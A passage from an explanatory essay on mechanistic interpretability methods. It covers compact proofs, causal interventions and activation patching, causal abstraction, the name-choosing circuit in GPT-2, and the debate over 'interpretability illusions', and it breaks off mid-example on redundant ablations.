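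The interventions had not helped to choose between the accounts. Wu and colleagues repeated those of Stander and colleagues on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53. These can't use the coset mechanism, because 53 is prime and the group has no smaller groups inside it to provide useful cosets. The accuracies were nevertheless similar:

| Intervention | Addition modulo 53 | Reordering five objects |
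|---|---|---|
| None | 99.55% | 99.99% |
| Swap the two inputs' embeddings | 3.85% | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of the left input's embeddings | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 99.69% | 100% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 99.88% | 100% |

Some of these results follow from the weights. We can write ReLU(s) as (s + |s|)/2, and in the formula above the contributions of s/2 cancel when we add up the neurons, leaving only those of |s|/2. Reversing both signs leaves |s| unchanged, and replacing ReLU with absolute value roughly doubles the scores. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, so the fact that it passes them is some evidence for it, but at least one quite different mechanism also passes them.

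### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues also tested the explanations with compact proofs, the method that *Evaluating Explanations* rated highest on its list of virtues. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues introduced the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it performs well without trying every input.

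The proof comes from a program called a verifier, which receives the weights and the explanation and returns an accuracy that the network is certain to reach. It must never return too high a number, even if the explanation is false. In the version that Wu and colleagues used, the verifier works as follows:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer.
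3. Calculate a limit on how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than this limit.

For example, suppose the idealised network scores the right answer 6 points above the next-best answer, and the differences between the two networks can reduce this margin by at most 4. Then the real network must also give the right answer. If the differences could reduce the margin by as much as 7, the verifier has to count the input as a failure, even if the real network gets it right.

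A better explanation can improve the proof in two ways. It can make the idealised network more like the real one, which raises the guaranteed accuracy, or it can reduce the number of cases to check, which shortens the proof. Gross and colleagues showed the trade-off with 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head, which gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it and copies what it attends to. There are almost 17 million possible inputs. These are the average results for three of their proofs:

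| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Also use the simplified account of attention | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof works because the head takes a weighted average, so if no single smaller number can cause an error, no mixture of smaller numbers can either. This proof needs about four million times fewer operations than running every input, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third proof needs 16 times fewer operations than the second, but its guarantee is much weaker because the simplified account leaves out small parts of the network.

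For networks that reorder five objects, the explanation based on sets of points implies that the idealised network has the same margin on all 14,400 inputs. The verifier can therefore find that margin with a single run. This verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, whereas the verifier based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network.

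This is good evidence for the new explanation in the networks where the proof worked. The coset verifier's failure is weaker evidence, because turning an informal explanation into a program takes judgement, and Wu and colleagues admit that they may have allowed for worse errors than necessary. The structure they found in the weights mostly settled the dispute, because it showed how each team could be right about the neurons and still miss the mechanism. The proofs showed that the new account was complete enough to guarantee the behaviour. Simplicity played little part, since the new account is more detailed than either of the old ones.

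The dispute is also only partly settled. Wu and colleagues inspected the 100 networks and found that 45 departed from their explanation. In some, the vector a varied between neurons, and in others some pairs of points were missing. The researchers discovered these gaps because the proofs failed, even though the networks had all the properties that the two earlier papers described.

### Where derivation stops working

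A guarantee about accuracy doesn't show that an explanation is the only correct one. Running every input through the network gives the best possible guarantee without any explanation. So the support for a mechanism comes from how much it shortens the proof, and two descriptions of the same weights might shorten it equally. The verifier also checks only the chosen property. Wu and colleagues tried to adapt their proofs to guarantee a low loss, which would also have covered the network's confidence, but got no meaningful result.

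A mechanism derived from one network's weights may not hold for another network, even one trained on the same task. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that transformers learn modular addition by one of two algorithms, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) has since proposed a single abstract one. The explanation based on sets of points also works less well for some other groups. For one group with 60 elements, it did not fit 78% of the networks.

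The most serious obstacle to using compact proofs on larger networks is that errors compound. In the transformers that pick the largest number, a product of several matrices determines how much attention each number gets. Replacing the whole product with a simple approximation causes only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately, they had to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. As a rough illustration, if each of 60 steps could enlarge an error by 10%, the final error could be about 300 times the original. In a real network, the errors may mostly cancel, but no one can use this in a proof without explaining why it happens.

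Gross and colleagues studied transformers with a single attention head and no MLP, and the networks in the group dispute had one hidden layer. In late 2026, Barez and colleagues still described grokking as the controlled setting where researchers have most completely shown how to track a mechanism as it forms. One proposal for larger networks would replace worst-case limits with estimates of how errors typically combine. This might make the method practical, but the method would no longer give a guarantee, and researchers would again need evidence that the parts they left out don't matter.

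## What an intervention on a feature establishes

Researchers cannot yet derive useful guarantees from the weights of a large language model, so they usually test a feature by changing it and measuring how the output changes. The conclusions they can draw depend on what counts as a cause and on what else the intervention affected.

In 2003, the philosopher James Woodward proposed what has become one of the most popular theories of causation. On his account, X causes Y if some ideal intervention on X would change Y or the probability of Y. Baumgartner and Gebharter's *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* quotes the full definition, which is relative to a list of variables. X is a direct cause of Y if an intervention on X changes Y while every other variable on the list stays fixed. It is a contributing cause if it affects Y through a chain of direct causes. Suppose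 the sentiment stored at a comma affects the verdict only through the attention heads that read it. The sentiment is a direct cause of the verdict if the list contains only those two variables, but only a contributing cause if the list also includes the heads.

### Woodward's conditions and an edited activation

Not every action that changes X is an ideal intervention on it. Suppose that a drug has no effect on a disease, but patients who take it recover faster because they expect to. The experimenter changed whether they took the drug and their recovery changed too, yet the drug did not cause it. To exclude such cases, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four conditions that Woodward places on an intervention on X with respect to Y:

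1. The intervention alone determines X, so the usual causes of X no longer affect it.
2. The intervention does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X.
3. Nothing that affects Y by a route that bypasses X also causes the intervention.
4. The intervention leaves the other causes of Y unchanged, except those that lie on the path from the intervention through X to Y.

Setting an activation to a chosen value meets the first condition, because the earlier layers no longer affect that value. Steering does not strictly meet it, because it adds to the value the earlier layers produced. On a single input the two can have the same effect, since adding 3 to a value of 2 is the same as setting the value to 5.

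The third condition is that the experimenter's choice of when to intervene must not depend on other causes of the outcome. Someone who checks the air pressure and then moves a barometer's needle to match will still find that low readings come before storms. A researcher would make the same mistake if she set the sentiment value to negative only in reviews that contain the word "horrible". She can avoid this by choosing the reviews at random, or by running the model on each review twice, with and without the intervention.

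The fourth condition, which is hard to meet in medicine, is easy to meet in a network. Within a forward pass, editing some of the activations at layer 6 does not change the weights, the earlier layers or the rest of layer 6, so anything that changes afterwards is caused by the edit.

The second condition causes the most trouble. The researcher edits a list of numbers but wants to draw a conclusion about sentiment. If the direction she edits also carries some information about whether the text is about a film, the edit changes that too, and the verdict may depend on it. Philosophers call such an intervention *fat-handed*. She can still conclude that these numbers affect the verdict, but to conclude that sentiment affects it, she needs the further premise that the direction carries nothing else that matters to the verdict.

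Tigges and colleagues compared editing the sentiment direction with editing random directions. This comparison shows that an arbitrary change isn't enough to reverse verdicts. It doesn't show that the edit changes only sentiment, because a random direction would also be unlikely to disturb whatever else the sentiment direction carries. A better check is to look for side effects, for example by testing whether the edited network still predicts words that fit a film review.

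Under Woodward's definition, a feature is causally relevant to an output if at least one intervention on the feature changes that output. One edit that reverses one verdict is enough, even if no text would ever give the feature the edited value. Showing that a feature is causally relevant therefore establishes little about how much of the network's ordinary behaviour it explains.

It is harder to show that a feature is irrelevant than to show that it has an effect. Suppose that a feature raises the score for "positive" by 2 through one route and lowers it by 2 through another. Ablating the feature leaves the score unchanged, but ablating it while holding the second route fixed lowers the score by 2. The feature is therefore a contributing cause even though its total effect is zero. An ablation can also have no effect because another component compensates for the missing feature.

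Critics have long complained that this kind of theory is circular, because intervening on something means causing it to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that the theory can't reduce causation to anything else, but denies that the circularity is vicious. We can check the four conditions without knowing whether X causes Y, as long as we know how the intervention relates to X and to the other causes of Y. In a network, the computational graph gives us most of this information.

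### Manipulation as a reason for belief

Woodward's theory explains what a causal claim means. In 1983, Ian Hacking and Nancy Cartwright used causal knowledge to defend the belief in unobservable things that van Fraassen had rejected. Both distrusted inferring a theory's truth from its explanatory success.

Hacking's example was an experiment in which physicists changed the charge on a superconducting metal ball by spraying it with electrons or positrons. He concluded, "if you can spray them, then they are real." On his view, we should believe in electrons because physicists routinely use them to produce effects in other things they want to study. The theories that describe electrons may still turn out to be wrong.

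Cartwright accepted inferences to a specific cause, but not to a theory's general laws. When her lemon tree was losing its leaves, she inferred that water had collected at the bottom of its barrel, drilled a hole, and watched the water run out. An inference like this can only be right if the cause exists, but an elegant set of laws can organise many facts without being true. Le Verrier's inferences to Neptune and Vulcan were both of the kind she accepted.

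Critics of this position say that it gives no reason to believe in things we can't manipulate. They also point out that we can seem to manipulate things that don't exist. For example, engineers can push a "hole" through a semiconductor with an electric field, but the hole is only a place where an electron is missing.

The second criticism matters more for features. Directions in the activations certainly exist, and researchers can add any direction they choose. But even if adding one changes the output as intended, this doesn't settle whether the network uses that direction as a variable. Hacking's standard would be more demanding, because it requires researchers to use the feature as a tool. For instance, they might set the sentiment direction to known values to learn how the network handles negation. Consistent results that they could check in other ways would be much better evidence for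 a sentiment variable than a change in the network's verdict.

### The calculations behind the three common edits

Let m(x) be a measure of the network's output on input x, such as its score for "positive" minus its score for "negative". Let m(x; do(h := c)) be the same measure after the researcher sets the activation h to c.

The average effect of an ablation over n inputs is

(1/n) Σᵢ [m(xᵢ) − m(xᵢ; do(h := c))],

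where c is zero or the mean of h over many texts. If m is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one, this is the fall in accuracy. The fall of 38 percentage points that Tigges and colleagues found was an average effect of this kind.

Activation patching uses two prompts, a clean one x and a corrupted one x̃ that differs in the respect under study. The researcher runs the network on the corrupted prompt, inserts one activation from the clean run, and calculates how much of the difference this restores:

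restored share = [m(x̃; do(h := h(x))) − m(x̃)] / [m(x) − m(x̃)].

If the clean review scores 3, the corrupted one scores −2 and the patched run scores 1.5, the patch has restored 3.5 points of the 5-point difference, or 70%.

She can also insert a corrupted activation into the clean run and measure how much of the difference disappears. The two experiments can give opposite results. Suppose that components A and B each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. If either is enough, the network's score is the larger of the two outputs. If both are necessary, it is the smaller. Patching A alone then gives the following results:

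| Experiment | Either is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Clean A in the corrupted run | 100% restored | 0% restored |
| Corrupted A in the clean run | 0% lost | 100% lost |

A researcher who ran only the first experiment would conclude that A matters completely or not at all, depending on how the network combines it with B. Joshi and colleagues therefore endorse an earlier recommendation to run both experiments, the first to test whether a component is sufficient and the second to test whether it is necessary.

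Editing an SAE feature takes one more step. The SAE describes h with a list of feature values z and reconstructs it as Dz, where the columns of D are the features' directions. The reconstruction misses something, e = h − Dz. If the researcher changed z to z′ and replaced h with Dz′, she would delete e as well, and the output might change for that reason alone. She therefore adds e back:

h′ = Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z).

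If she changes nothing, h′ equals h. But any sentiment information the SAE failed to capture is in e, so the edit leaves it unchanged.

Removing an SAE feature in this way differs from removing everything along its direction. For example, if two features have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and both have a value of 2, then Dz = (3.2, 1.6). If h is (3.2, 1.7), setting the first feature to zero gives h′ = (1.2, 1.7). The activation still extends 1.2 along the first direction because the second feature points partly the same way. Removing everything along the first direction would instead give (0, 1.7), which also deletes part of the second feature. In a paper, "ablating the feature" could mean either edit, and the second is more likely to be fat-handed.

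### Association, intervention and counterfactual

On the first of the three rungs of Pearl's ladder, a probe that predicts the sentiment of new film reviews shows only that sentiment can be decoded from the activations.

On the second rung, a researcher sets the sentiment value to negative in many reviews and compares the resulting verdicts with those the model gives without the edit. She can then say how much this edit changes verdicts, on average, on reviews like these.

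The third rung concerns a single case, for example whether the network would have classified a particular review as negative if its sentiment value had been lower. An average effect isn't enough to determine this. Suppose that lowering the value reduces the score for "positive" by 2 on half of the reviews and raises it by 2 on the other half, perhaps because those are sarcastic. The average effect is zero, even though the edit changed the score of every review.

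Joshi and colleagues hold that counterfactual claims about networks "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". They rely on Pearl's three-step procedure for answering a counterfactual question. *Abduction* uses the observed case to infer the hidden factors that produced it, *action* sets the variable to its new value, and *prediction* works out the result with the hidden factors held fixed. They argue that patching performs only the action step, because it comes without a causal model that specifies the hidden factors.

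This is a serious problem in medicine. If a patient took a drug and recovered, nobody can observe what would have happened to her without it. Doctors would have to infer everything else about her that affected her recovery.

A network's output depends only on its weights, its input and, if it samples its words, the random numbers used. A researcher can rerun the network on the same input with the same random numbers and change one activation. The researcher has no hidden factors to infer, and the known functions from layer to layer are the causal model that Pearl's procedure requires.

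This reply seems right for claims about activations. Rerunning the model shows whether this review would have received a different verdict if the activation at layer 6 had been a particular list of numbers. It also shows whether a head was necessary for this verdict, given a stated replacement for the head's output. Joshi and colleagues present necessity as a counterfactual claim that needs evidence from the third rung, but for a single input, two runs provide that evidence.

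Their argument is much stronger for claims about concepts. One such claim is that the verdict would have been negative if the network had taken the reviewer to be hostile. Countless lists of activations could count as "taking the reviewer to be hostile", and they may lead to different verdicts. The researcher also has to decide whether to keep the emotional intensity and the topic the same, and the network's graph has no variables with those names. To find out which edit corresponds to the concept, she would need the kind of supervision Joshi and colleagues have in mind, which is controlled examples such as pairs of reviews that differ only in hostility.

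A rerun on one review also doesn't show what the same edit would do on another, or whether changing something else could have changed the verdict too.

### From causal relevance to representation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions for representation, which they paraphrase from a 2023 proposal by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) gives Harding's names for them: *information* (the activations carry information about a property), *use* (the network relies on that information for its task) and *misrepresentation* (the activations could in principle get the property wrong).

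Philosophers disagree about the third condition. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* treats it as redundant for its own account of belief. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects it, arguing that whether something represents correctly or incorrectly does not, on its own, explain why a system succeeds or fails. The paper also objects that Harding's conditions depend on the task, so we couldn't say that a network represents sentiment in general, only that it does so when it classifies reviews.

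Inducing misrepresentation is a useful experiment even if misrepresentation isn't part of what "representation" means. Ablating a direction may lower accuracy simply because it damages the network. Inserting a negative sentiment value while the network processes a positive review should make it classify the review as negative, and general damage is less likely to produce that mistake consistently. Relativity to a task also seems harmless if a researcher claims only that a feature drives one behaviour.

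### Testing a program against a network

To support a claim about a feature's causal role, a researcher has to show that the feature performs a stated step. One way is to write the hypothesized algorithm as a short program and compare how the program and the network respond to the same change. Atticus Geiger and colleagues, who developed this approach, call a program a *causal abstraction* of the network if intervening on the program's variables has the same effects on the output as the corresponding interventions on parts of the network.

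Imagine a network that decides whether the two clauses of a review agree in sentiment. Each clause has one adjective, "good" (+1) or "bad" (−1), and may contain "not", which counts as −1 if it is present and +1 if it is absent. The proposed program has two intermediate variables:

P = first adjective × first negation,

Q = second adjective × second negation,

answer = P × Q.

An answer of +1 means the clauses agree. "The film was not bad and the cast was good" gives P = (−1)(−1) = 1 and Q = 1, so the answer is +1.

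The researcher thinks that some activation h in the network holds P. To test this, she takes two reviews, a base and a source. She runs the program on the base review but sets P to the value it has for the source. She runs the network on the base review but replaces h with its value from the source. This is an *interchange intervention*. The *interchange accuracy* is the share of pairs for which the program and the network give the same answer.

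Suppose that there are two candidate networks. In one, h really holds P. In the other, h holds only the first adjective, and a later layer multiplies it by the negation. Both networks give the right answer to every ordinary review, so their behaviour can't distinguish them. Let the base review be "The film was good and the cast was good", and try each possible first clause as the source:

| Source's first clause | Program's answer | Answer if h holds P | Answer if h holds the adjective |
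|---|---|---|---|
| "The film was good" | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| "The film was bad" | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| "The film was not good" | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| "The film was not bad" | +1 | +1 | −1 |

In the third row, the first clause of the source is negative, so the program sets P to −1 and outputs that the clauses disagree. The second network receives only the adjective "good", and the base review contains no "not", so the network outputs that they agree. Interchange accuracy is 4/4 for the first network and 2/4 for the second.

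The result depends on which pairs of reviews the researcher uses. The second network matches the program whenever both first clauses contain "not" or neither does. If one clause in ten contains "not", the network would score 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% on randomly chosen pairs, although h never holds the clause's sentiment. It would score zero on pairs where only one of the two first clauses contains "not". So the researcher needs pairs for which rival accounts of h predict different outputs, just as she needs hard negatives to test a description of a feature.

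She also has to test Q, then swap in P and Q together, each from a different source. In a real network, P may not correspond to a single component, so *distributed alignment search* looks for the direction or subspace that gives the highest interchange accuracy, then tests it on new pairs. Joshi and colleagues value this method because it makes the hypothesis explicit, but they place it on the second rung of Pearl's ladder because it measures how well the program and the network match over many pairs. A high score also doesn't rule out other programs that fit.

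### A circuit for choosing a name

A well-known circuit in a language model came from interventions like these. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the smallest GPT-2 model usually continues with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how it does this and proposed a circuit of 26 of its 144 attention heads, sorted into seven groups.

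In their account, some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Others use this information to stop the heads near the end of the network from attending to "John". Those final heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Some other heads make the right answer less likely, and some do the copying when the usual heads are missing.

Wang and colleagues measured the network's margin, which is its score for the right name minus its score for the repeated one. The margin averaged 3.56 in the full network, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. They then replaced the outputs of all the heads outside the circuit with averages from similar sentences that used other names. The margin fell to 87% of its original value, about 3.1, or odds of about 22 to 1.

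This experiment tests whether the circuit is nearly sufficient for the behaviour. Wang and colleagues also tested whether it was complete, by ablating the same heads in the circuit and in the full network and checking whether both got worse by a similar amount. The circuit's heads can be removed in 2²⁶ (about 67 million) combinations, so they could try only some. They searched for combinations that affected the circuit and the network differently and found some, so the circuit leaves out something the network uses.

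The result was an important early demonstration that researchers could describe a circuit for a natural task from end to end. It supports the claim that these heads produce most of the margin on sentences with this structure. It is weaker evidence that each group of heads performs the step its name suggests, because the figure would still be 87% if the groups divided the work differently.

For several years, researchers tested new methods on different tasks with different measures, so it was hard to tell which methods worked best. In 2025, Aaron Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which covers five models and four tasks, including choosing a name. One part of the benchmark compares methods for finding the components and connections that matter for a task, and the other compares methods for finding where a network holds a given variable.

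In the benchmark's part on circuits, two families of methods did best: those that estimate the effects of many patches at once, and those that learn which connections to keep. In the part on variables, distributed alignment search did best, and SAE features did no better than individual neurons. So a method that starts from a stated variable and trains on interventions has an advantage over one that looks for sparse patterns in recorded activations, which may not include that variable. This is partly because the benchmark scores methods by interventions, but the result still matters to anyone using an SAE feature as evidence for a causal role claim.

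### When the feature is part of the behaviour it explains

A mechanism claim is a claim that the circuit's activity makes up the behaviour, so the circuit is part of what it explains. Woodward's theory is about causes that are separate from their effects. Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, adapted it in 2007 to say when a part belongs to a mechanism. On his account, called *mutual manipulability*, it is enough that changing the part changes the behaviour of the whole and that changing the behaviour of the whole changes the part.

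Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, use the example of a roundworm that backs away when someone taps its head. If experimenters disable a certain touch neuron, the worm doesn't back away, and if they tap the worm, the neuron fires. They infer that the neuron is part of the mechanism for backing away. Someone who studies a language model's verdicts on reviews can likewise ablate an attention head to see whether the verdicts change, and change a review to see whether the head responds.

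Baumgartner and Gebharter object that the behaviour of a whole can't change unless the behaviour of some part does. Any action that changes the whole therefore also changes its parts directly, by a route that doesn't go through the whole, which violates Woodward's second condition. They conclude that no ideal intervention on a whole with respect to its parts is possible. If mutual manipulability required one, nothing would count as part of a mechanism.

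Their own solution returns to inference to the best explanation, and they suggest treating this unavoidable overlap as evidence. If every attempt to change the behaviour of the whole also changes something in a certain set of parts, the best available explanation is that those parts make up the behaviour.

*A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* makes the blunter point that scientists do these experiments all the time, so something must be wrong with the objection. Craver and colleagues offer a more detailed reply. When experimenters tap the worm, they change the start of the process, not the process as a whole. The tap comes first, the neuron fires next, and the worm moves last, so each experiment tests an ordinary causal relation between separate events. For the film reviews, there would be three experiments:

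1. Run the network on a hostile review, ablate the head and check whether the negative verdict disappears.
2. Insert the head's output from a hostile review into a neutral one and check whether the verdict becomes negative.
3. Run the network on a hostile review without any edit and check whether the head produces that output when the verdict is negative.

If all three tests succeed, the head lies causally between the review and the verdict. Craver and colleagues regard this as sufficient evidence that the head is part of the mechanism, but not as necessary, because redundant parts may fail the tests.

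*Rethinking interlevel experiments* argues that this reply succeeds only by reducing the relation between part and whole to a causal chain. Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that the new account does not specify what is *not* part of a mechanism, and that "causally between" has several possible meanings. The reduction matters to philosophers who think that constituting something is different from causing it, but a researcher who claims that a head helps to turn reviews into verdicts can accept it. The failure to specify what is not part of a mechanism should concern her more, because she also wants to know which heads to leave out of the circuit.

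Craver and colleagues also require that the activity experimenters produce in a part match the activity it shows when the mechanism runs normally. Brushing a worm's head with a hair makes its touch neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation can kill that neuron. Both causal relations are real, but together they don't imply that brushing the worm kills the neuron. The condition applies directly to steering. Suppose real reviews give a sentiment feature values between 0 and 3, and steering reverses the verdict only when it pushes the value to 20. The reversal shows that the feature can affect the verdict, but not that it does so when the network processes a real review.

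## When an intervention misleads

An intervention can change a network's output exactly as a hypothesis predicts, even though the unmodified network produces that output in some other way. Removing a component can also leave the output unchanged, even though the network relies on that component.

### A patch that opens an unused route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) described the best-known false positive, which can occur when a researcher patches a single direction from one run into another. The patch can change the output only if the direction has different values in the two runs and later parts of the network respond to it. A direction that the network uses for the concept meets both conditions, but so can a direction that combines two unrelated parts. The *disconnected* part varies with the concept but has no effect on anything later in the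 network. The *dormant* part could affect the output but has the same value on all ordinary inputs. Patching the combined direction uses the variation in the disconnected part to change the dormant part, which then changes the output.

Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example in which the activation is three numbers, (h₁, h₂, h₃), and the network outputs h₂ + h₃. Input A produces the activation (2, 0, 1) and input B produces (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0. The first number differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is zero for both inputs, so the third accounts for the whole difference between the outputs.

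Now patch the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from A into B:

h′ = h_B + [v · (h_A − h_B)] v = (0, 0, 0) + √2 v = (1, 1, 0).

The output rises from 0 to 1, just as if the network had received input A. But the third number is still zero, so the whole effect came through the second number, which the network never uses to tell A from B. Patching the parts separately reveals the problem:

| Patched from A into B | Resulting activation | Output |
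|---|---|---|
| First number | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Second number | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Third number | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction v | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in the smallest GPT-2, on the task of choosing the name that a sentence has not repeated. In the known circuit, one group of heads sends the later name-copying heads information about whether the repeated name came first or second. An MLP layer between the two groups seemed to contribute almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction in this layer that would push the model towards the wrong name when they patched it between sentences with the names in opposite orders. They did the same for the nearby residual stream.

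Each patch's score is the percentage of the model's margin in favour of the right name that the patch removed. A score above 100% means that the patched model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
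| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

The direction in the MLP layer removed almost half of the margin, but most of this effect depended on a part that cannot affect the output by itself. Copying everything in the layer slightly helped the model to give the right answer. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect without its disconnected part. (For the residual stream, "disconnected" means only that the three main heads that copy the name don't read it.)

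An MLP layer can contain many such directions. This one computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them into 768, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues replaced the layer's weights with random ones and still found a direction with a stronger effect than the original, so a search for a direction that works can succeed even in a layer that has learned nothing.

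### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues regard such results as illusions. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, answer that the results are discoveries about how networks represent things. They argue that the test for illusions also rejects good directions.

One example is a small network that copies its input x. Its activation is (x, 0, x) and its output is 2h₂ + h₃, so the third number carries the input to the output. The test removes the part of the third direction, (0, 0, 1), that doesn't affect the output, which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector has only 20% of the original effect, so the test seems to show, wrongly, that the third direction is an illusion.

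The 20% figure depends on not rescaling the shorter vector. Makelov and colleagues rescale what remains to length one, which gives the patch its full effect in this example, although Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the drop larger. The test fails here with or without rescaling. With it, the bad direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also has its full effect, and without it, the bad direction keeps 40%, more than the good one. The output is a single number, so it responds to only one direction, and removing the components that don't affect it leaves both candidates pointing in that direction. The test should be more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP layer's output has 768 numbers.

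Another objection concerns how to measure success. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that a patch can halve the log odds of the right name without changing the answer, as when the name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one that halves the log odds matters even if it can't change the answer alone.

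Wu and colleagues' own results support this reply. They used DAS on the attention heads that supply the signal about the names' positions. Patching a direction in any single head never produced the intended answer, but patching one in the attention layer's combined output produced it about 48% of the time. For example, if the margin is 3.5 and each of three heads can remove 1.5, no single head can change the answer, but all three together can. Zero accuracy from patching one component therefore doesn't show that the component does nothing.

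Wu and colleagues have a stronger case against a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues made a larger GPT-2 complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". This experiment trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so training may have found a direction that only returns the other prompt's answer. The experiment on names avoids this weakness because it used different names, objects and sentence templates for training and testing.

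Wu and colleagues repeated Makelov and colleagues' search and also got about 4% accuracy in the MLP layer, compared with 70% in the residual stream. The two groups still disagree about whether a direction that works only when someone patches it is part of how the network computes. Makelov and colleagues admit that this question has no definite answer in the copying network, because rotating its three coordinates swaps the good and bad directions. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP layer with other components.

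Both sides can accept that the MLP direction is causally relevant, because changing it changes the output. But this effect is not good evidence for a mechanism claim. Copying the whole layer, including any name signal it sends, did not push the model towards the wrong name. The layer could contain two signals that always cancel, but Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely, because their results suggest that almost every MLP layer between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair.

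### When one direction does more than the whole activation

Comparing a direction with the whole activation also reveals a more common problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, start from a formula that is approximately true for small changes. Let Δ be the difference between the activations in the two runs, and let w be the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to each number. Patching along a direction d of length one then changes the output by

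(w · d)(d · Δ).

If we divide the activation into perpendicular directions, the effects of patching each one add up to w · Δ, the effect of patching the whole activation. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole activation only if the remaining directions together move the output the opposite way.

Suppose the activations in two runs differ by Δ = (1, 0), and the output is the dot product of the activation with w = (1, 1). Patching the whole activation changes the output by 1. Patching only along the direction halfway between Δ and w changes it by 1.21, and patching along the perpendicular direction changes it by −0.21. The halfway patch has a larger effect than the full patch because it also changes the second coordinate, which is the same in both runs. If w is (0, 1) instead, patching the whole activation has no effect, but patching along the halfway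 direction changes the output by 0.5. Makelov and colleagues described this second case.

DAS usually trains its direction to make the desired answer as probable as possible, so it tends to find directions with this extra effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested DAS in six models with 124 million to 1 billion parameters, at one word and one layer at a time. Patching the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 such sites. At 4,300 sites, patching the direction changed the output although patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, even when combined with patching another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of changing the entire input.

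Some interventions had large effects at sites where the network does little. Tanyel and Ayvaz gave a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, film reviews that named an emotion with a verb, such as "cherished". Patching the verb's whole activation at layer 10 had 9% of the effect of swapping the entire review, but patching only the learned direction had 86%. Most of the effect of patching the direction came from making later attention heads attend to the verb more than they normally would. When they held the attention patterns fixed, 89% of that effect disappeared.

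They also changed the training objective. At the last activation before the output, where copying the whole activation is equivalent to changing the input, directions trained with the usual objective had a median effect 1.6 to 3 times the true effect, depending on the model. Directions trained to match the true effect typically came within 3% of it. The excess therefore comes largely from how DAS chooses the direction, so a larger effect is not a reason to think DAS has isolated the concept better. This also weakens the evidence from benchmarks that reward methods for producing the intended output.

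A researcher can measure the effect of patching the whole activation with a few extra runs, and Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend always reporting it. But this measurement is not enough to determine whether a direction is the right one. In the example with three numbers, patching v and patching everything both raise the output to 1, so comparing the two effects does not reveal the problem. And patching the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine has a larger effect than patching the whole activation.

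Makelov and colleagues had other evidence for that direction. The heads that signal the names' positions write to it. Its cosine similarity with the direction to which the name-copying heads are most sensitive is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 typically for two random directions. These checks connect the direction to the components before and after it in the ordinary computation.

### Causes that an ablation misses

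False negatives often arise because a network has more than one way to reach the same answer. Suppose that a model classifies a review as negative if it finds either a hostile adjective or a hostile verb, and that a different head detects each. Of 100 negative reviews, 90 contain both, five contain only the adjective and five only the verb. Ablations then give the following results:

| Ablated | Verdicts that change |
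|---|---|
| The adjective head | 5 |
| The verb head | 5 |
| Both heads | 100 |

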